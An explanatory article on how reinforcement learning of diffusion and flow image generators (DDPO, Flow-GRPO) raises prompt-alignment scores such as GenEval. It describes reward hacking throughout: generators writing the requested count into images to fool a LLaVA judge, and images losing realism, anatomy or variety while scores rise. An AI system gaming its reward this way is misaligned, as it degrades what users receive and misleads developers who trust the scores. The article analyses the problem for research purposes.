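# Reward hacking when diffusion and flow image generators are trained by reinforcement learning on prompt-alignment scores

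## What does it mean to reward an image generator for following its prompt?

A text-to-image model is a program that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. The better ones make images that pass for photographs, but the images do not always show what the prompt asked for. A request for four giraffes can bring back three, and a request for a dog to the right of a tie can put the dog on the left. Prompt alignment is the name for how faithfully an image shows the objects, counts, colours, relations and text that its prompt asks for. (AI researchers also use "alignment" for the much wider question of whether a system does what people intend. Here it only ever means agreement between image and prompt.)

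Since 2023, researchers have tried to improve prompt alignment with reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a system makes an attempt, receives a score called the reward, and changes so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. For an image generator, the attempt is an image, and a second program scores it by checking it against the prompt. The scores go up, often by a lot, but sometimes the images get worse at the same time. Researchers call this reward hacking.

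### From noise to image

Most current image generators are diffusion or flow models. Both start from random noise, like the static on an old television, and turn it into a picture over many small steps.

To train a diffusion model, developers gradually add noise to captioned images until no picture is left. A neural network learns to reverse this process by predicting a slightly cleaner image from a noisy one, its caption and the step number. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and applies the network repeatedly. The usual samplers also add a little random noise to the network's prediction at each step. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner et al., 2023) used 50 steps per image. Many systems work on a compressed version of the image instead of its pixels, which reduced computation enough to make the technique practical, according to the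 survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Liu, Shao et al., 2024).

A flow model is trained on blends of a real image x₀ and a sample of noise x₁, given by xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁, with t between 0 and 1. The network learns to predict the velocity x₁ − x₀, which points along the straight line from image to noise. To generate an image, the model starts from noise at t = 1 and follows the predicted velocities back to t = 0. Only the starting noise is random, so each random seed gives one image. This makes reinforcement learning harder, because it works by trying variations. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds randomness to the steps. Its generator was Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a flow model that takes 40 steps by default.

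### Why the pictures miss their prompts

In both designs, the training loss is the squared error between the network's prediction and the right answer at one noise level. The loss has no term for the number of giraffes or for which side of the tie the dog is on. If the model learns to get these details right at all, it does so as a by-product of imitating captioned images.

Most of this research measures its results with *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023), a benchmark of 553 short prompts made by filling templates with everyday objects. An object detector checks whether each image is correct. The prompts test six skills. The table gives an example of each, with the share of images that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium got right before any reinforcement learning, according to the Flow-GRPO experiments.

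| Skill | Prompts | Example | Correct before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 80 | a photo of a dog | 0.98 |
| Two objects | 99 | a photo of a dog and a tie | 0.78 |
| Counting | 80 | a photo of three dogs | 0.50 |
| Colours | 94 | a photo of a green dog | 0.81 |
| Position | 100 | a photo of a dog right of a tie | 0.24 |
| Attribute binding | 100 | a photo of a brown dog and a red tie | 0.52 |

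The model can draw a dog, and usually a dog and a tie, but it puts them in the right places only a quarter of the time. "Attribute binding" means giving each object the colour the prompt specifies for it. A common failure is to swap the colours, such as drawing a red dog with a brown tie when the prompt asks for a brown dog with a red tie.

The cause is not known, but part of the trouble may lie in the text encoder, which converts the prompt into numbers for the image network. Many generators use the encoder from CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. In *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024) point out that CLIP's encoders often treat a sentence as a "bag of words", conflating "the horse is eating the grass" with "the grass is eating the horse". An image network that receives nearly the same numbers for "dog right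 of a tie" and "tie right of a dog" has little information for telling the two prompts apart.

CLIP's text encoder can't fully explain the poor scores on position. The IF family of generators uses a large language encoder, T5-XXL, instead of CLIP's. When Ghosh and colleagues tested three sizes of IF, attribute binding rose with size from 0.14 to 0.35, while position stayed between 0.10 and 0.15. They suggest that position may need different training data or a still better text encoder. The largest IF model also tended to place the first-named object on the left, which is wrong for a prompt like "a dog right of a tie". The researchers also searched a huge collection of real captioned images for matches to the GenEval prompts, and only 3% of the images retrieved for the position prompts satisfied them. The search used CLIP, however, so it may have missed some matching images in the collection.

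Most of these prompts are now easy for newer generators. In a human study of eight models, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (*GenEval 2*, 2025) found that the four strongest satisfied at least 94.8% of the original prompts once a language model had expanded the wording. They then wrote harder prompts, each combining three to ten objects, attributes and relations, and the best model fully satisfied only 35.8% of them. Counting and spatial relations were again among the weaknesses.

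### Why reinforcement learning

Ordinary training makes a model imitate its data, which is not quite what anyone wants from it. Black and colleagues argued this using the example of image file size. Captions almost never mention file size, so a prompt cannot ask for a small file, but a computer can measure the size of any image instantly. Their method needs only that measurement. It treats the generator as a policy, meaning an agent whose actions are its denoising steps, and adjusts it to raise the average of r(x₀, c), the reward for image x₀ under prompt c. Developers can treat the reward as a black box, without knowing how it changes with each pixel, and they do not have to collect example images that follow the prompt correctly.

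The same reasoning applies to prompt alignment. It is hard to specify what makes something an image of three dogs, but a detector can count the dogs. Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so an automatic score that roughly agrees with people seems attractive.

### Three kinds of alignment reward

GenEval checks images with an object detector, a network that finds known kinds of object in an image and draws a box around each. If the detector finds a dog and a tie in an image made from the prompt "a photo of a dog right of a tie", it returns the box coordinates and a confidence value for each. GenEval keeps detections with confidence above 0.3 (0.9 for counting prompts) and passes the image if the centre of the dog's box is far enough to the right of the centre of the tie's box. The required distance depends on the size of the boxes. To check colours, GenEval cuts each object out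 of its background and uses CLIP to choose among the basic colour names.

GenEval grades images pass or fail as a benchmark, but it can give partial credit when used as a training reward. In Liu and colleagues' Flow-GRPO version, the reward for a counting prompt is 1 − |N_gen − N_ref| / N_ref, where N_gen is the number of objects found and N_ref the number requested, so an image with three of the four requested giraffes scores 0.75. For a position prompt, an image gets part of the reward for containing the right objects and the rest for arranging them correctly.

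An optical character recognition (OCR) model outputs the letters it detects in an image. It has nothing to check for the dog and the tie, because that prompt asks for no writing, but it can score a prompt such as "a sign that says 'KENNEL'". The Flow-GRPO reward for such prompts is max(1 − N_e / N_ref, 0), where N_e is the smallest number of single-letter edits that would turn the rendered text into the requested text and N_ref is here the length of the requested text. A sign reading "KENEL" needs one edit to match the six-letter word, so it earns about 0.83. It would earn the same if it were blurred or floating in mid-air, as long as the letters stayed readable.

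The third kind of judge is a vision-language model, a language model that also takes images as input, and developers have to decide what to ask it. Black and colleagues had one such model, LLaVA, answer the question "what is happening in this image?" and rewarded the similarity between its answer and the prompt. *TIFA* (2023) splits the prompt into several multiple-choice questions (which animal is in the picture? on which side of the tie is it?) and scores the share that the model answers correctly. VQAScore, introduced by Lin and colleagues, puts the whole prompt into one question, roughly "Does this figure show 'a photo of a dog right of a tie'?", and takes the probability that the model assigns to the answer "Yes". This gives a score between 0 and 1 for any prompt, including those that no detector rule covers. *DEPICT* (2026), a newer alignment measure, still uses VQAScore's question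 as one of its components.

GenEval has become less reliable since its release, when its judgments matched those of human annotators on 83% of images and annotators agreed with each other on 88%. Kamath and colleagues found that its scores were within about three points of human judgment for older Stable Diffusion models but 17.7 points too low for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. *EPIC* (2026), which describes a method for steering generators while they produce an image, also reports evidence that GenEval fails correct images. GPT-5.5 reviewed 227 of the paper's images that GenEval had failed and judged 190 of them correct, though another model's opinion is weaker evidence than a person's.

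In these comparisons, the detector was mostly too strict. Reinforcement learning raises a different worry, because agreement measured on ordinary images is weak evidence of agreement on images from a generator trained over thousands of attempts to produce what the detector accepts.

### Reward hacking and its two forms

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, define reward hacking as optimising an imperfect proxy in a way that makes performance on the true objective worse. For image generators, this means the trained score rises while the images lose some of what the score was meant to stand for. Developers want a good picture of what the prompt describes, and the alignment score is a proxy for that. A blurry picture of a dog on the correct side of a tie would therefore be a success only if alignment were the sole goal. Liu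 and colleagues accordingly count a loss of quality or diversity as hacking in the Flow-GRPO experiments.

Such a loss can come about in two ways, and they call for different evidence.

Sometimes the scoring model is wrong about whether an image matches its prompt. Black and colleagues trained a generator on prompts that asked for a certain number of animals, and based the reward on LLaVA's description of each image. The generator began writing the number into the picture. One image shows eight turtles beneath lettering that reads something like "sixx ttutttas". LLaVA treated the lettering as evidence of the count, so the reward went up even though the image didn't match its prompt.

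In other cases the judge is right that the picture contains the dog and the tie, with the dog on the right, but the picture has lost realism, detail or variety, which the reward did not measure. In a mild example from the same work, Black and colleagues rewarded pictures of animals riding bikes, playing chess and washing dishes, and nearly all the images drifted towards a cartoon style that the reward did not specify. They guess that either pictures of chess-playing animals in the original training data are more often cartoons than photographs, or LLaVA recognises simple drawings more easily. Whether the drift counts as a loss depends on whether the user wanted a photograph.

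The clearer damage is to anatomy and geometry. Hong and colleagues trained the generator Janus-Pro on a detector reward and, separately, on a vision-language reward. They found simpler scenes centred on the requested objects, with less realism and less variety. Duplicated limbs and warped tennis rackets were common. Janus-Pro builds an image piece by piece, as a language model builds a sentence, so it is neither a diffusion model nor a flow model, and these results carry over only by analogy. Hong and colleagues also tested the rewards in a way that does not depend on the generator. They assembled 202 pairs of images, one clean and one with such a defect. The detector scored both images the same in 143 pairs and the vision-language reward did so in 149, so a malformed object often scored as well as a correctly formed one.

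This second form makes up most of the published evidence. That may be partly because labs can check for it by running an automatic quality score over thousands of images, whereas someone has to count the turtles in an image to catch a wrong number. Still, the second form is harder to dismiss as a bug in one judge, because it would remain even if the detector never made a mistake.

In the Flow-GRPO experiments, two versions of the same generator both improved from 0.63 to 0.95 on GenEval, the alignment score, but one kept its picture quality while the other's pictures became much worse. This difference in quality must have a cause other than the alignment score.

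## How do DDPO and Flow-GRPO turn a score into a change in the model?

A detector gives a finished image a single score, such as 0.75. Producing the image took dozens of passes through a large neural network, and developers need a rule for turning the score into a small change in each of the network's weights. Black and colleagues supplied such a rule for diffusion models, called DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimization). Flow-GRPO, by Liu and colleagues, does the same for flow models. GRPO stands for group relative policy optimization, a technique that had already worked well for language models. Two Flow-GRPO runs can reach the same score with very different pictures, so it matters exactly what the rule strengthens and what it leaves alone.

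### Denoising as a decision process

Black and colleagues treat each denoising step as one action by the generator. The table lists the other parts of the decision process. Steps are numbered from T down to 0.

| Part of the decision process | In image generation |
|---|---|
| State | the prompt c, the step number t and the current noisy image xₜ |
| Action | the slightly cleaner image xₜ₋₁ |
| Policy | the probability, under the network's weights θ, of moving from xₜ to each possible xₜ₋₁ |
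| Reward | r(x₀, c) for the finished image, and zero at every earlier step |

Each run starts from a random prompt and pure noise. The program scores only the finished picture, so if the dog ends up on the wrong side of the tie, the low score applies equally to all 50 steps, regardless of which ones caused the mistake.

The point of splitting the process into steps is that the training rule needs to know how probable the model's own output was. For a whole image this probability is out of reach, because countless different sequences of noisy images could have led to the same picture. For a single step it is easy. The network predicts a mean, μ_θ(xₜ, c, t), and the sampler adds Gaussian noise of a preset size σₜ. The log-probability of the step is then

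log p_θ(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) = −‖xₜ₋₁ − μ_θ(xₜ, c, t)‖² / (2σₜ²) + constant

so a step is more probable the closer it lands to the network's prediction.

Black and colleagues compared DDPO with reward-weighted regression, which treats the whole image as a single action. It retrains the generator on its own images with the ordinary denoising loss, giving more weight to high-scoring images. This loss only approximates the probability of an image. The comparison used three tasks, which rewarded small image files, large image files and high aesthetic scores, and DDPO reached clearly higher rewards on all of them.

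### DDPO's gradient

To raise the average reward J, DDPO changes the weights in the direction

∇J = E[ Σₜ ∇ log p_θ(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) · r(x₀, c) ]

where E is an average over denoising runs. For every step of every run, the computer works out the weight change that would make the step more probable, then multiplies it by the reward of the finished image. (Statisticians call this the score-function estimator. The "score" in that name has nothing to do with the reward.)

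To make a step more probable, the update moves the predicted mean towards the point where the step landed, in the direction of the random noise that the sampler added. If that noise helped to put the dog on the right, the updated network predicts a little of the same shift without the noise.

The reward r appears in the formula only as a multiplier, so it can be a black box. This helps with alignment rewards such as a detector's object count. The count usually stays the same when a pixel gets slightly brighter, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and gives no direction for improvement. Some other methods pass the reward's gradient back through the denoising steps, but they work only with differentiable rewards, as Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *PRDP*.

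The drawback is that a score doesn't show which features of the image produced it. When Black and colleagues rewarded small files, the generator satisfied the reward by removing backgrounds and smoothing whatever remained. When they rewarded large files, it did so by adding sharp edges and fine noise, and it eventually produced nothing but noise.

### Reusing images, within limits

The formula holds only for images from the current weights, so after one update the whole batch is out of date. To get several updates from each batch, Black and colleagues also used an importance-sampling version. It multiplies each term by the ratio

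ρₜ = p_θ(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) / p_θ_old(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c)

where θ_old are the weights that made the images. The ratio corrects for the fact that the new weights would have taken the same step more or less often. With it, a batch of 256 images gave four updates instead of one, and rewards rose slightly faster.

The correction becomes unreliable when the two sets of weights drift apart. DDPO therefore uses clipping, a technique from PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning method. Once the new weights have made a well-rewarded step more probable by a set margin, that step stops contributing to the update. Black and colleagues needed a margin of 0.0001, which is very small by the standards of the field. Deng and colleagues found DDPO unstable without clipping even on 45 prompts. Clipping limits how far one batch can move the weights, but it doesn't limit the total distance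 over many batches, because each batch starts from the weights the previous one produced.

DDPO trains only the denoising network and leaves the text encoder frozen. If the encoder gives two prompts similar embeddings, training can only make the denoising network respond more strongly to the small differences between them.

### Comparing images of the same prompt

Most alignment rewards are never negative, so with raw rewards the formula makes even bad images more probable and relies on increasing the probability of good ones by more. Prompts also differ in difficulty. Even a dull photo of a dog satisfies "a photo of a dog", while the best of many attempts at a dolphin riding a bike may still fail. Black and colleagues therefore kept a running mean and standard deviation of the rewards for each prompt, subtracted the mean from each new reward and divided by the standard deviation. The formula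 then makes an image more probable only if it scores above the mean for its prompt.

Deng and colleagues showed in 2024 how much DDPO depended on per-prompt normalisation. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 45 prompts of the form "A painting of a [animal]", with a reward from HPSv2, a model that predicts which images people prefer. Training was unstable without the normalisation and stable with it. When they used more than 100,000 prompts, DDPO produced irrelevant images or meaningless noise, and the average HPSv2 score on training prompts ended at 0.2464, below the untrained model's 0.2685.

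They conjecture that this happened because each prompt came up only about five times in the whole run. That was too few to estimate the prompt's usual reward, so DDPO used the average reward over all the prompts in a batch instead. The 45-prompt experiment makes this explanation plausible but does not rule out other causes in the larger run.

GRPO avoids the problem by making many images for one prompt at once and comparing them with each other, so a prompt needs to come up only once. To use this method, Flow-GRPO first had to make the flow model's steps random.

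### Adding randomness to a flow model

A flow model's usual sampler follows the ordinary differential equation (ODE) dxₜ = v_θ dt, where v_θ is the predicted velocity. The sampler adds no randomness after the starting noise, so reinforcement learning has little to explore and there is no usable probability for computing the ratio ρₜ. In principle, one can recover a probability by estimating how much the flow expands or compresses the space around each image, but Liu and colleagues note that this takes a lot of computation.

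They replaced the ODE with a stochastic differential equation (SDE), which adds a random push at every moment. In the form that a computer runs, each step is

xₜ₊Δₜ = xₜ + [ v_θ + (σₜ² / 2t)(xₜ + (1 − t)v_θ) ] Δt + σₜ √|Δt| ε

where ε is fresh Gaussian noise and Δt is negative, because t runs downwards. Without the two terms in σₜ, this would be the ordinary sampler.

The middle term, xₜ + (1 − t)v, is the network's estimate of the noise in the current image. The network learns to predict x₁ − x₀, so we can substitute that for v and (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁ for xₜ. Everything then cancels except x₁, the noise. Each step subtracts a little extra of this noise, and the last term adds fresh noise in its place. The two amounts balance when the steps are small. Liu and colleagues prove that, in continuous time, the noisy images at every t have the same distribution as under the original sampler. With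 40 steps, they could see no difference in quality between images from the two samplers.

A single setting, a, controls how much noise goes in:

σₜ = a √(t / (1 − t))

With a = 0.7, the value Liu and colleagues chose, σₜ is 2.1 at t = 0.9, 0.7 at t = 0.5 and 0.23 at t = 0.1, so most of the variation enters while the picture is still mostly noise. In their experiments on text rendering, a = 0.1 gave too little exploration and the reward rose slowly. Raising a to 0.7 sped up learning, but raising it further to 1.0 did not help. Much larger values damaged the images so badly that every reward was zero and training failed.

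Generating all these images takes a lot of computation, so Flow-GRPO uses only 10 steps per image during training and returns to the normal 40 once training is finished. In tests without a KL penalty, this made training more than four times as fast and did not reduce the final reward. Cutting further to 5 steps did not reliably help. The 10-step images have visible colour drift and blurred detail, but they still work for training because all the images in a group share these defects and Flow-GRPO uses only the differences between them. However, the detector scores rougher images during training than the ones users eventually get.

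### The group advantage

For each prompt, Flow-GRPO makes a group of G = 24 images and scores them all. The group advantage of image i is its reward Rᵢ minus the mean of the group, divided by the group's standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

Groups of four are enough to show how it behaves.

| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
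| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | no signal |
| 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1, +1, −1, +1 |
| 0.90, 0.91, 0.90, 0.91 | 0.905 | 0.005 | −1, +1, −1, +1 |

In the top row, the one successful image gets a push three times as strong as the opposite push on each failure. The imbalance grows with group size. A lone success among 24 images gets +4.80, and each failure gets −0.21. Late in training the imbalance reverses. If 23 images score 1 and one scores less, that one gets −4.80, whether its reward was 0 or 0.75. So a detector that misses an object in a correct image can cause one of the strongest corrections in the batch.

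When all the rewards in a group are equal, the model has nothing to learn from. This is harmless if every image is right, but it also happens if every image is wrong. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) gives the chance that every image fails as (1 − p)^G, where p is the chance that one image succeeds and G is the number of images in the group. At p = 0.02 and G = 24, this is 62%.

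Partial credit helps the generator learn only those parts of a prompt that at least one image in the group gets right. Suppose none of the 24 images has the dog to the right of the tie, but some contain both objects and others only one. Training on this group can make the generator more likely to draw both objects, but not to arrange them correctly, since no image received credit for the arrangement.

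Training on other prompts can help the model with a prompt it has never gotten right, because all prompts share the same weights. Black and colleagues saw this with "a dolphin riding a bike". The original model never produced that image, and they doubt that training on that prompt alone would have helped, but success with easier animals carried over. Zhang and Liu expect such transfer when many prompts fail for the same reason. If the generator tends to ignore the word "right" whatever the objects are, a correction learned from dogs and ties should also help with cups and umbrellas.

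### The full update

The advantages then enter an objective that Flow-GRPO maximises:

(1/G) Σᵢ (1/T) Σₜ [ min( ρₜⁱ Aᵢ, clip(ρₜⁱ, 1 − η, 1 + η) Aᵢ ) − β D_KL ]

Here ρₜⁱ is the same ratio as in DDPO, for step t of image i, and η is the clipping margin. If an image has a positive advantage, raising the probability of its steps increases the objective until the ratio reaches 1 + η. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability increases the objective until the ratio falls to 1 − η. When an update has moved a step's probability in the wrong direction, the min selects the unclipped term, so the full correction still applies. The last term is the KL penalty, which penalizes the generator for departing from the reference model, a frozen copy of the generator from before reinforcement learning.

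The same Aᵢ multiplies every step of an image's run, so a step that set the dog's position gets as much credit as one that only touched up the carpet.

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and adds to a weight matrix the product of two much thinner, trainable ones. At their rank of 32, a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 would need 64,000 trainable numbers instead of a million. They trained on 24 GPUs with images of 512 by 512 pixels. For the GenEval task, they chose the mix of prompts by how badly the original model did on each skill. Of these prompts, 41% tested positions, 29% counts and 18% attribute binding, and none tested single objects.

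The Flow-GRPO paper also tested other ways of learning from the same groups of images. One fine-tuned the generator on the best image of each group, and another, based on direct preference optimization (DPO), trained it to favour the best image over the worst. Flow-GRPO beat all the alternatives by a wide margin on the two tasks where the methods were compared, composition and human preference.

### Small differences at full strength

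The bottom two rows of the table have identical advantages because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the scores. A gap of one hundredth therefore produces the same advantages as the gap between pass and fail.

Many reward models give nearly the same score to similar images of one prompt. If we ignore clipping and the KL penalty, the gradient contains the factor 1/σ_r, where σ_r is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When σ_r falls from 0.5 to 0.005, the same raw difference in reward has 100 times the effect on the gradient, even though that difference may be only a quirk of the scoring model. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call this amplification "illusory advantage" and argue that it is a root cause of reward hacking.

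The problem also appeared in another flow model, FLUX.1-dev, trained with Flow-GRPO in groups of eight. With HPSv2 as the reward, colours became oversaturated. With UnifiedReward, scores kept rising while the pictures turned unnaturally dark. The evidence for hacking here is how the images look. Three quality scores not used in training all rose slightly in the UnifiedReward run, including Aesthetic Score, which went from 6.13 to 6.31.

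Dividing by a small number does not explain the dark pictures by itself, because it enlarges real differences as much as false ones, and a reward model that scores images within a narrow range may still rank them correctly. The reward model must also have a consistent bias toward dark images, which the division then amplifies. Random errors in the scores would largely cancel out across groups, but a consistent bias would add up. For example, if a reward model always gives darker images an extra 0.01, then in any group whose images are otherwise about equal, the advantages depend mostly on darkness.

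The experiments also do not isolate the division as the cause. When Wang and colleagues replaced the scores with win rates from pairwise comparisons, the artifacts disappeared, but they also changed the reward model.

The diagnosis probably applies less to detector rewards than to HPSv2 and UnifiedReward. Detector rewards change in coarse steps, such as when the count goes from three giraffes to four, so two images rarely have a tiny difference in score. Rewards from vision-language models seem more likely to have this problem. VQAScore, for example, is a probability and can differ in the third decimal place between two images that a person would call equally good.

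### Noise that the network cannot change

In both DDPO and Flow-GRPO, the network sets the mean of each step, but developers fix the amount of noise around it beforehand. Training can therefore shift the centre of the distribution of possible next images but cannot widen it. Zhang and Liu contrast this with language models, which output a probability for every possible next word. Reinforcement learning can make a language model's choices more varied where variety raises the score. An image generator that fails on all 24 attempts has no comparable way to search more widely on the next 24.

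Fixed noise does not guarantee varied pictures, because the network still controls how noise turns into an image. The network also responds smoothly to changes in the noise, so raising the probability of one successful run tends to pull runs from similar noise towards the same result. In the extreme case, every random seed would give one of the few images that scored best. Zhang and Liu compare this to making 24 images, keeping the best one and building that choice into the weights. This reasoning covers a single update. Each later group comes from the changed model, so the range of possible images can shift over a long run. Still, the reasoning suggests that variety is easier to lose than to gain.

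### Features that come along with the reward

Each image gets a single advantage. When an image with the dog on the correct side gets an advantage of +1, the update makes everything about that image more probable, including the lighting, the background and the way the dog's legs attach to its body. Whether any of these features becomes more common in later images depends on how often it appears with a high score within the group.

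Suppose 12 of the 24 images pass, each with an advantage of +1, and 12 fail, each with −1. Suppose also that 9 of the passing images have plain backgrounds but only 4 of the failing ones do, perhaps because the detector finds objects more easily without clutter. The 13 images with plain backgrounds then have an average advantage of +0.38, and the 11 with busy backgrounds average −0.45. If this pattern repeats over thousands of prompts, training steadily pushes the model towards plain backgrounds, although neither the prompts nor the scoring rule mentions them. This could be how the cartoon style spread through Black and colleagues' pictures of animals, if their guess is right that LLaVA recognises simple drawings more easily.

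Drawing the dog on the right and drawing it against a blank wall both go with a higher reward, so the update makes both more likely, regardless of what the developers intended.

On average, the reward neither encourages nor discourages a feature that is equally common among passing and failing images, so it does not preserve that feature. Sharp fur and correct anatomy depend on the same weights as the dog's position. If they get worse as those weights change, the detector's score may not change. The KL penalty is the only term in Flow-GRPO that counteracts this decline.

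## How far do the alignment scores rise, and how much of the rise is real?

Flow-GRPO raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.63 to 0.95. The model may now be able to draw scenes it couldn't draw before. It may also just need fewer tries to draw scenes it could already draw, or its images may have become easier for the detector to classify. To tell these explanations apart, we first need to know which features of an image raise the reward.

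### What earns credit in the GenEval reward

The training reward for an image is the mean of its scores on each requirement in the prompt. Each requested object is scored as 1 − |N_gen − N_ref| / N_ref, where N_gen is the number generated and N_ref the number requested, the same formula as for counting prompts. If the prompt asks for one dog, an image with one dog scores 1 on that requirement, an image with no dogs or two dogs scores 0, and an image with three dogs scores −1. The score for a colour requirement is the share of the requested objects that have the right colour. A position requirement scores either 1 or 0, with no partial score for a nearly correct position.

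Zhang and Liu report that when the arrangement is wrong, the released code records a 0 and a 1 instead of a single 0. An image with one dog and one tie in the wrong places therefore scores (1 + 1 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 0.75 instead of (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.67.

The table shows the possible rewards for a position prompt and the share of images at each reward level, measured on GenEval's 100 position prompts with 32 images per prompt.

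| Reward | What the detector finds | Original model | After Flow-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | both objects once, arranged as asked | 15.7% | 94.3% |
| 0.75 | both objects once, in another arrangement | 24.3% | 1.6% |
| 1/3 | one object missing or doubled | 38.3% | 3.6% |
| 0 or less | two or more counting errors | 21.7% | 0.5% |

Suppose four images for "a photo of a dog right of a tie" score 0.75, 0.75, 1/3 and 1/3. Their mean is 0.54 and their standard deviation is 0.21, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The update favours drawing both objects but contains no information about where the dog should go. If anything, it strengthens any wrong arrangement that the two better images share.

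If one image is correct, with rewards of 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 1/3, the advantages become +1.22, +0.17, +0.17 and −1.57. Training then reinforces the correct arrangement much more than the wrong one, although its strongest effect is still to discourage the image with a missing or doubled object.

### How far the scores rose

Liu and colleagues made their training prompts from GenEval's templates but excluded the test prompts, including versions that only swap the order of the two objects. The table's middle columns show scores on the official test. The right columns come from a separate run, which left 20 kinds of object out of training and then tested the model on them.

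| Skill | Official test, before | Official test, after | Unseen objects, before | Unseen objects, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Two objects | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| Counting | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Colours | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Position | 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.26 | 0.84 |
| Attribute binding | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| Overall | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.90 |

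Position improved most, from the weakest skill by far to nearly perfect. For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.84 overall and 0.75 on position.

The other headline result is for written text. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write about 20,000 training prompts and 1,000 test prompts that asked for a sign with particular words on it, and accuracy on the test prompts rose from 0.59 to 0.92. This accuracy is the average letter-by-letter reward, not the share of signs with the right words, so a 17-letter sign with one wrong letter still scores 0.94. Zhang and Liu checked 200 of the test prompts and found that the model got the whole string right in 19% of images before training and 64% after, while the average reward on the same images rose from 0.54 to 0.92. The released code also gives the full reward whenever the requested string appears somewhere in the recognised text, even with extra words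 around it.

Later experiments reached similar scores. Wang and Yu (2025), in *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching*, showed that Flow-GRPO's random sampler adds too much noise when the steps are large. With ten equal steps and the usual noise setting of a = 0.7, their formula gives a noise level of about 0.415 after the step from t = 0.5 to t = 0.4, instead of the scheduled 0.4. These errors accumulate and leave visible grain in the images that the reward model scores.

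Wang and Yu changed the sampler so that the noise level follows the schedule. The model then learned faster, but its final GenEval score was 0.97, the same as in their own run of Flow-GRPO. For text, the new sampler reached 0.975 and the old one 0.966. They describe performance on GenEval as "nearing saturation", which is consistent with the tie, because a benchmark can't separate two methods once both pass almost every prompt.

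*dFlowGRPO* (Wan, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to discrete flow models, which build an image from a fixed vocabulary of small pieces, called tokens, by replacing random tokens with better ones over several steps. Training raised the GenEval score of their generator, FUDOKI, from 0.61 to 0.93. The trained model scored between 0.925 and 0.930 when they repeated the test with other random seeds, so lucky sampling does not explain the rise.

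However, Wan and colleagues trained and tested without classifier-free guidance, a common technique that compares the network's predictions with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. With guidance, the original FUDOKI already scores 0.77, so someone who normally uses guidance would see a gain of 0.16, half of the reported 0.32.

### Unseen objects, larger numbers and other benchmarks

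In the run with unseen objects, the model improved on every GenEval skill for objects that appeared in none of its training prompts, and its position score rose from 0.26 to 0.84. This suggests that it did not just learn to handle the 80 kinds of object in GenEval's prompts. It had seen the other objects in its original training, so the ability to arrange, count and colour carried over to things it could already draw. Wan and colleagues ran the same kind of test on FUDOKI. Its overall score on 20 unseen kinds of object rose from 0.56 to 0.77, and its position score from 0.32 to 0.71.

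Counting carried over less completely. Liu and colleagues trained a model to draw two, three or four objects, then asked it for five or six. It succeeded 48% of the time, up from 13%, so it had learned something about number beyond the cases in its training.

Liu and colleagues tested the GenEval-trained model, without further training, on T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark of more varied prompts that combine several objects, properties and relations.

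| Category | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the picture (2D-spatial) | 0.285 | 0.545 |
| Depth, such as in front or behind (3D-spatial) | 0.374 | 0.447 |
| Number | 0.593 | 0.675 |
| Shape | 0.567 | 0.613 |
| Colour | 0.799 | 0.838 |
| Other relations | 0.315 | 0.320 |
| Texture | 0.734 | 0.724 |

The largest gain by far was in the skill that GenEval training covered most. The score for texture, which the GenEval prompts never mention, fell by 0.01, though this could be chance.

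Researchers disagree about how demanding this test is. Liu and colleagues describe its objects and relations as substantially different from the training data. Wan and colleagues, who also saw gains on it, point out that its prompts about colour, position and number resemble GenEval's. Their results on DPG-Bench support the more cautious view. FUDOKI scored 77.95 on that benchmark before GenEval training and 77.86 after. Wan and colleagues suggest that DPG-Bench's longer and more complex prompts may explain the lack of improvement.

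### Counting the original model's attempts

An average score cannot show whether a model has gained an ability or has become more consistent at one it already had. Zhang and Liu tried to separate the two by measuring pass@k, the chance that at least one of k images for a prompt is correct.

They generated 32 images for each of the 553 GenEval prompts, once with the original Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and once with the version that Liu and colleagues had trained and released. Both models started from the same 32 random seeds and used the ordinary sampler, without added noise. If m of n images are correct, the estimate is

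pass@k = 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of n. The fraction is the chance that k images drawn from the n are all wrong. If 4 of 32 images are correct, pass@1 is 0.125 and pass@8 is already 0.70.

Zhang and Liu count an image as correct only if its training reward is exactly 1, which requires the exact number of each object. GenEval's official rule is more lenient and would pass a picture of two dogs for "a photo of a dog". Under the official rule, the original model scored 0.64 and the trained one 0.94 on these images, close to the published figures. Under the strict rule, they scored 0.51 and 0.91. The difference between the rules comes entirely from images with surplus objects, which made up 13% of the original model's output and less than 3% of the trained model's. Training therefore also removed many surplus objects, an improvement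 that is mostly not reflected in the official score.

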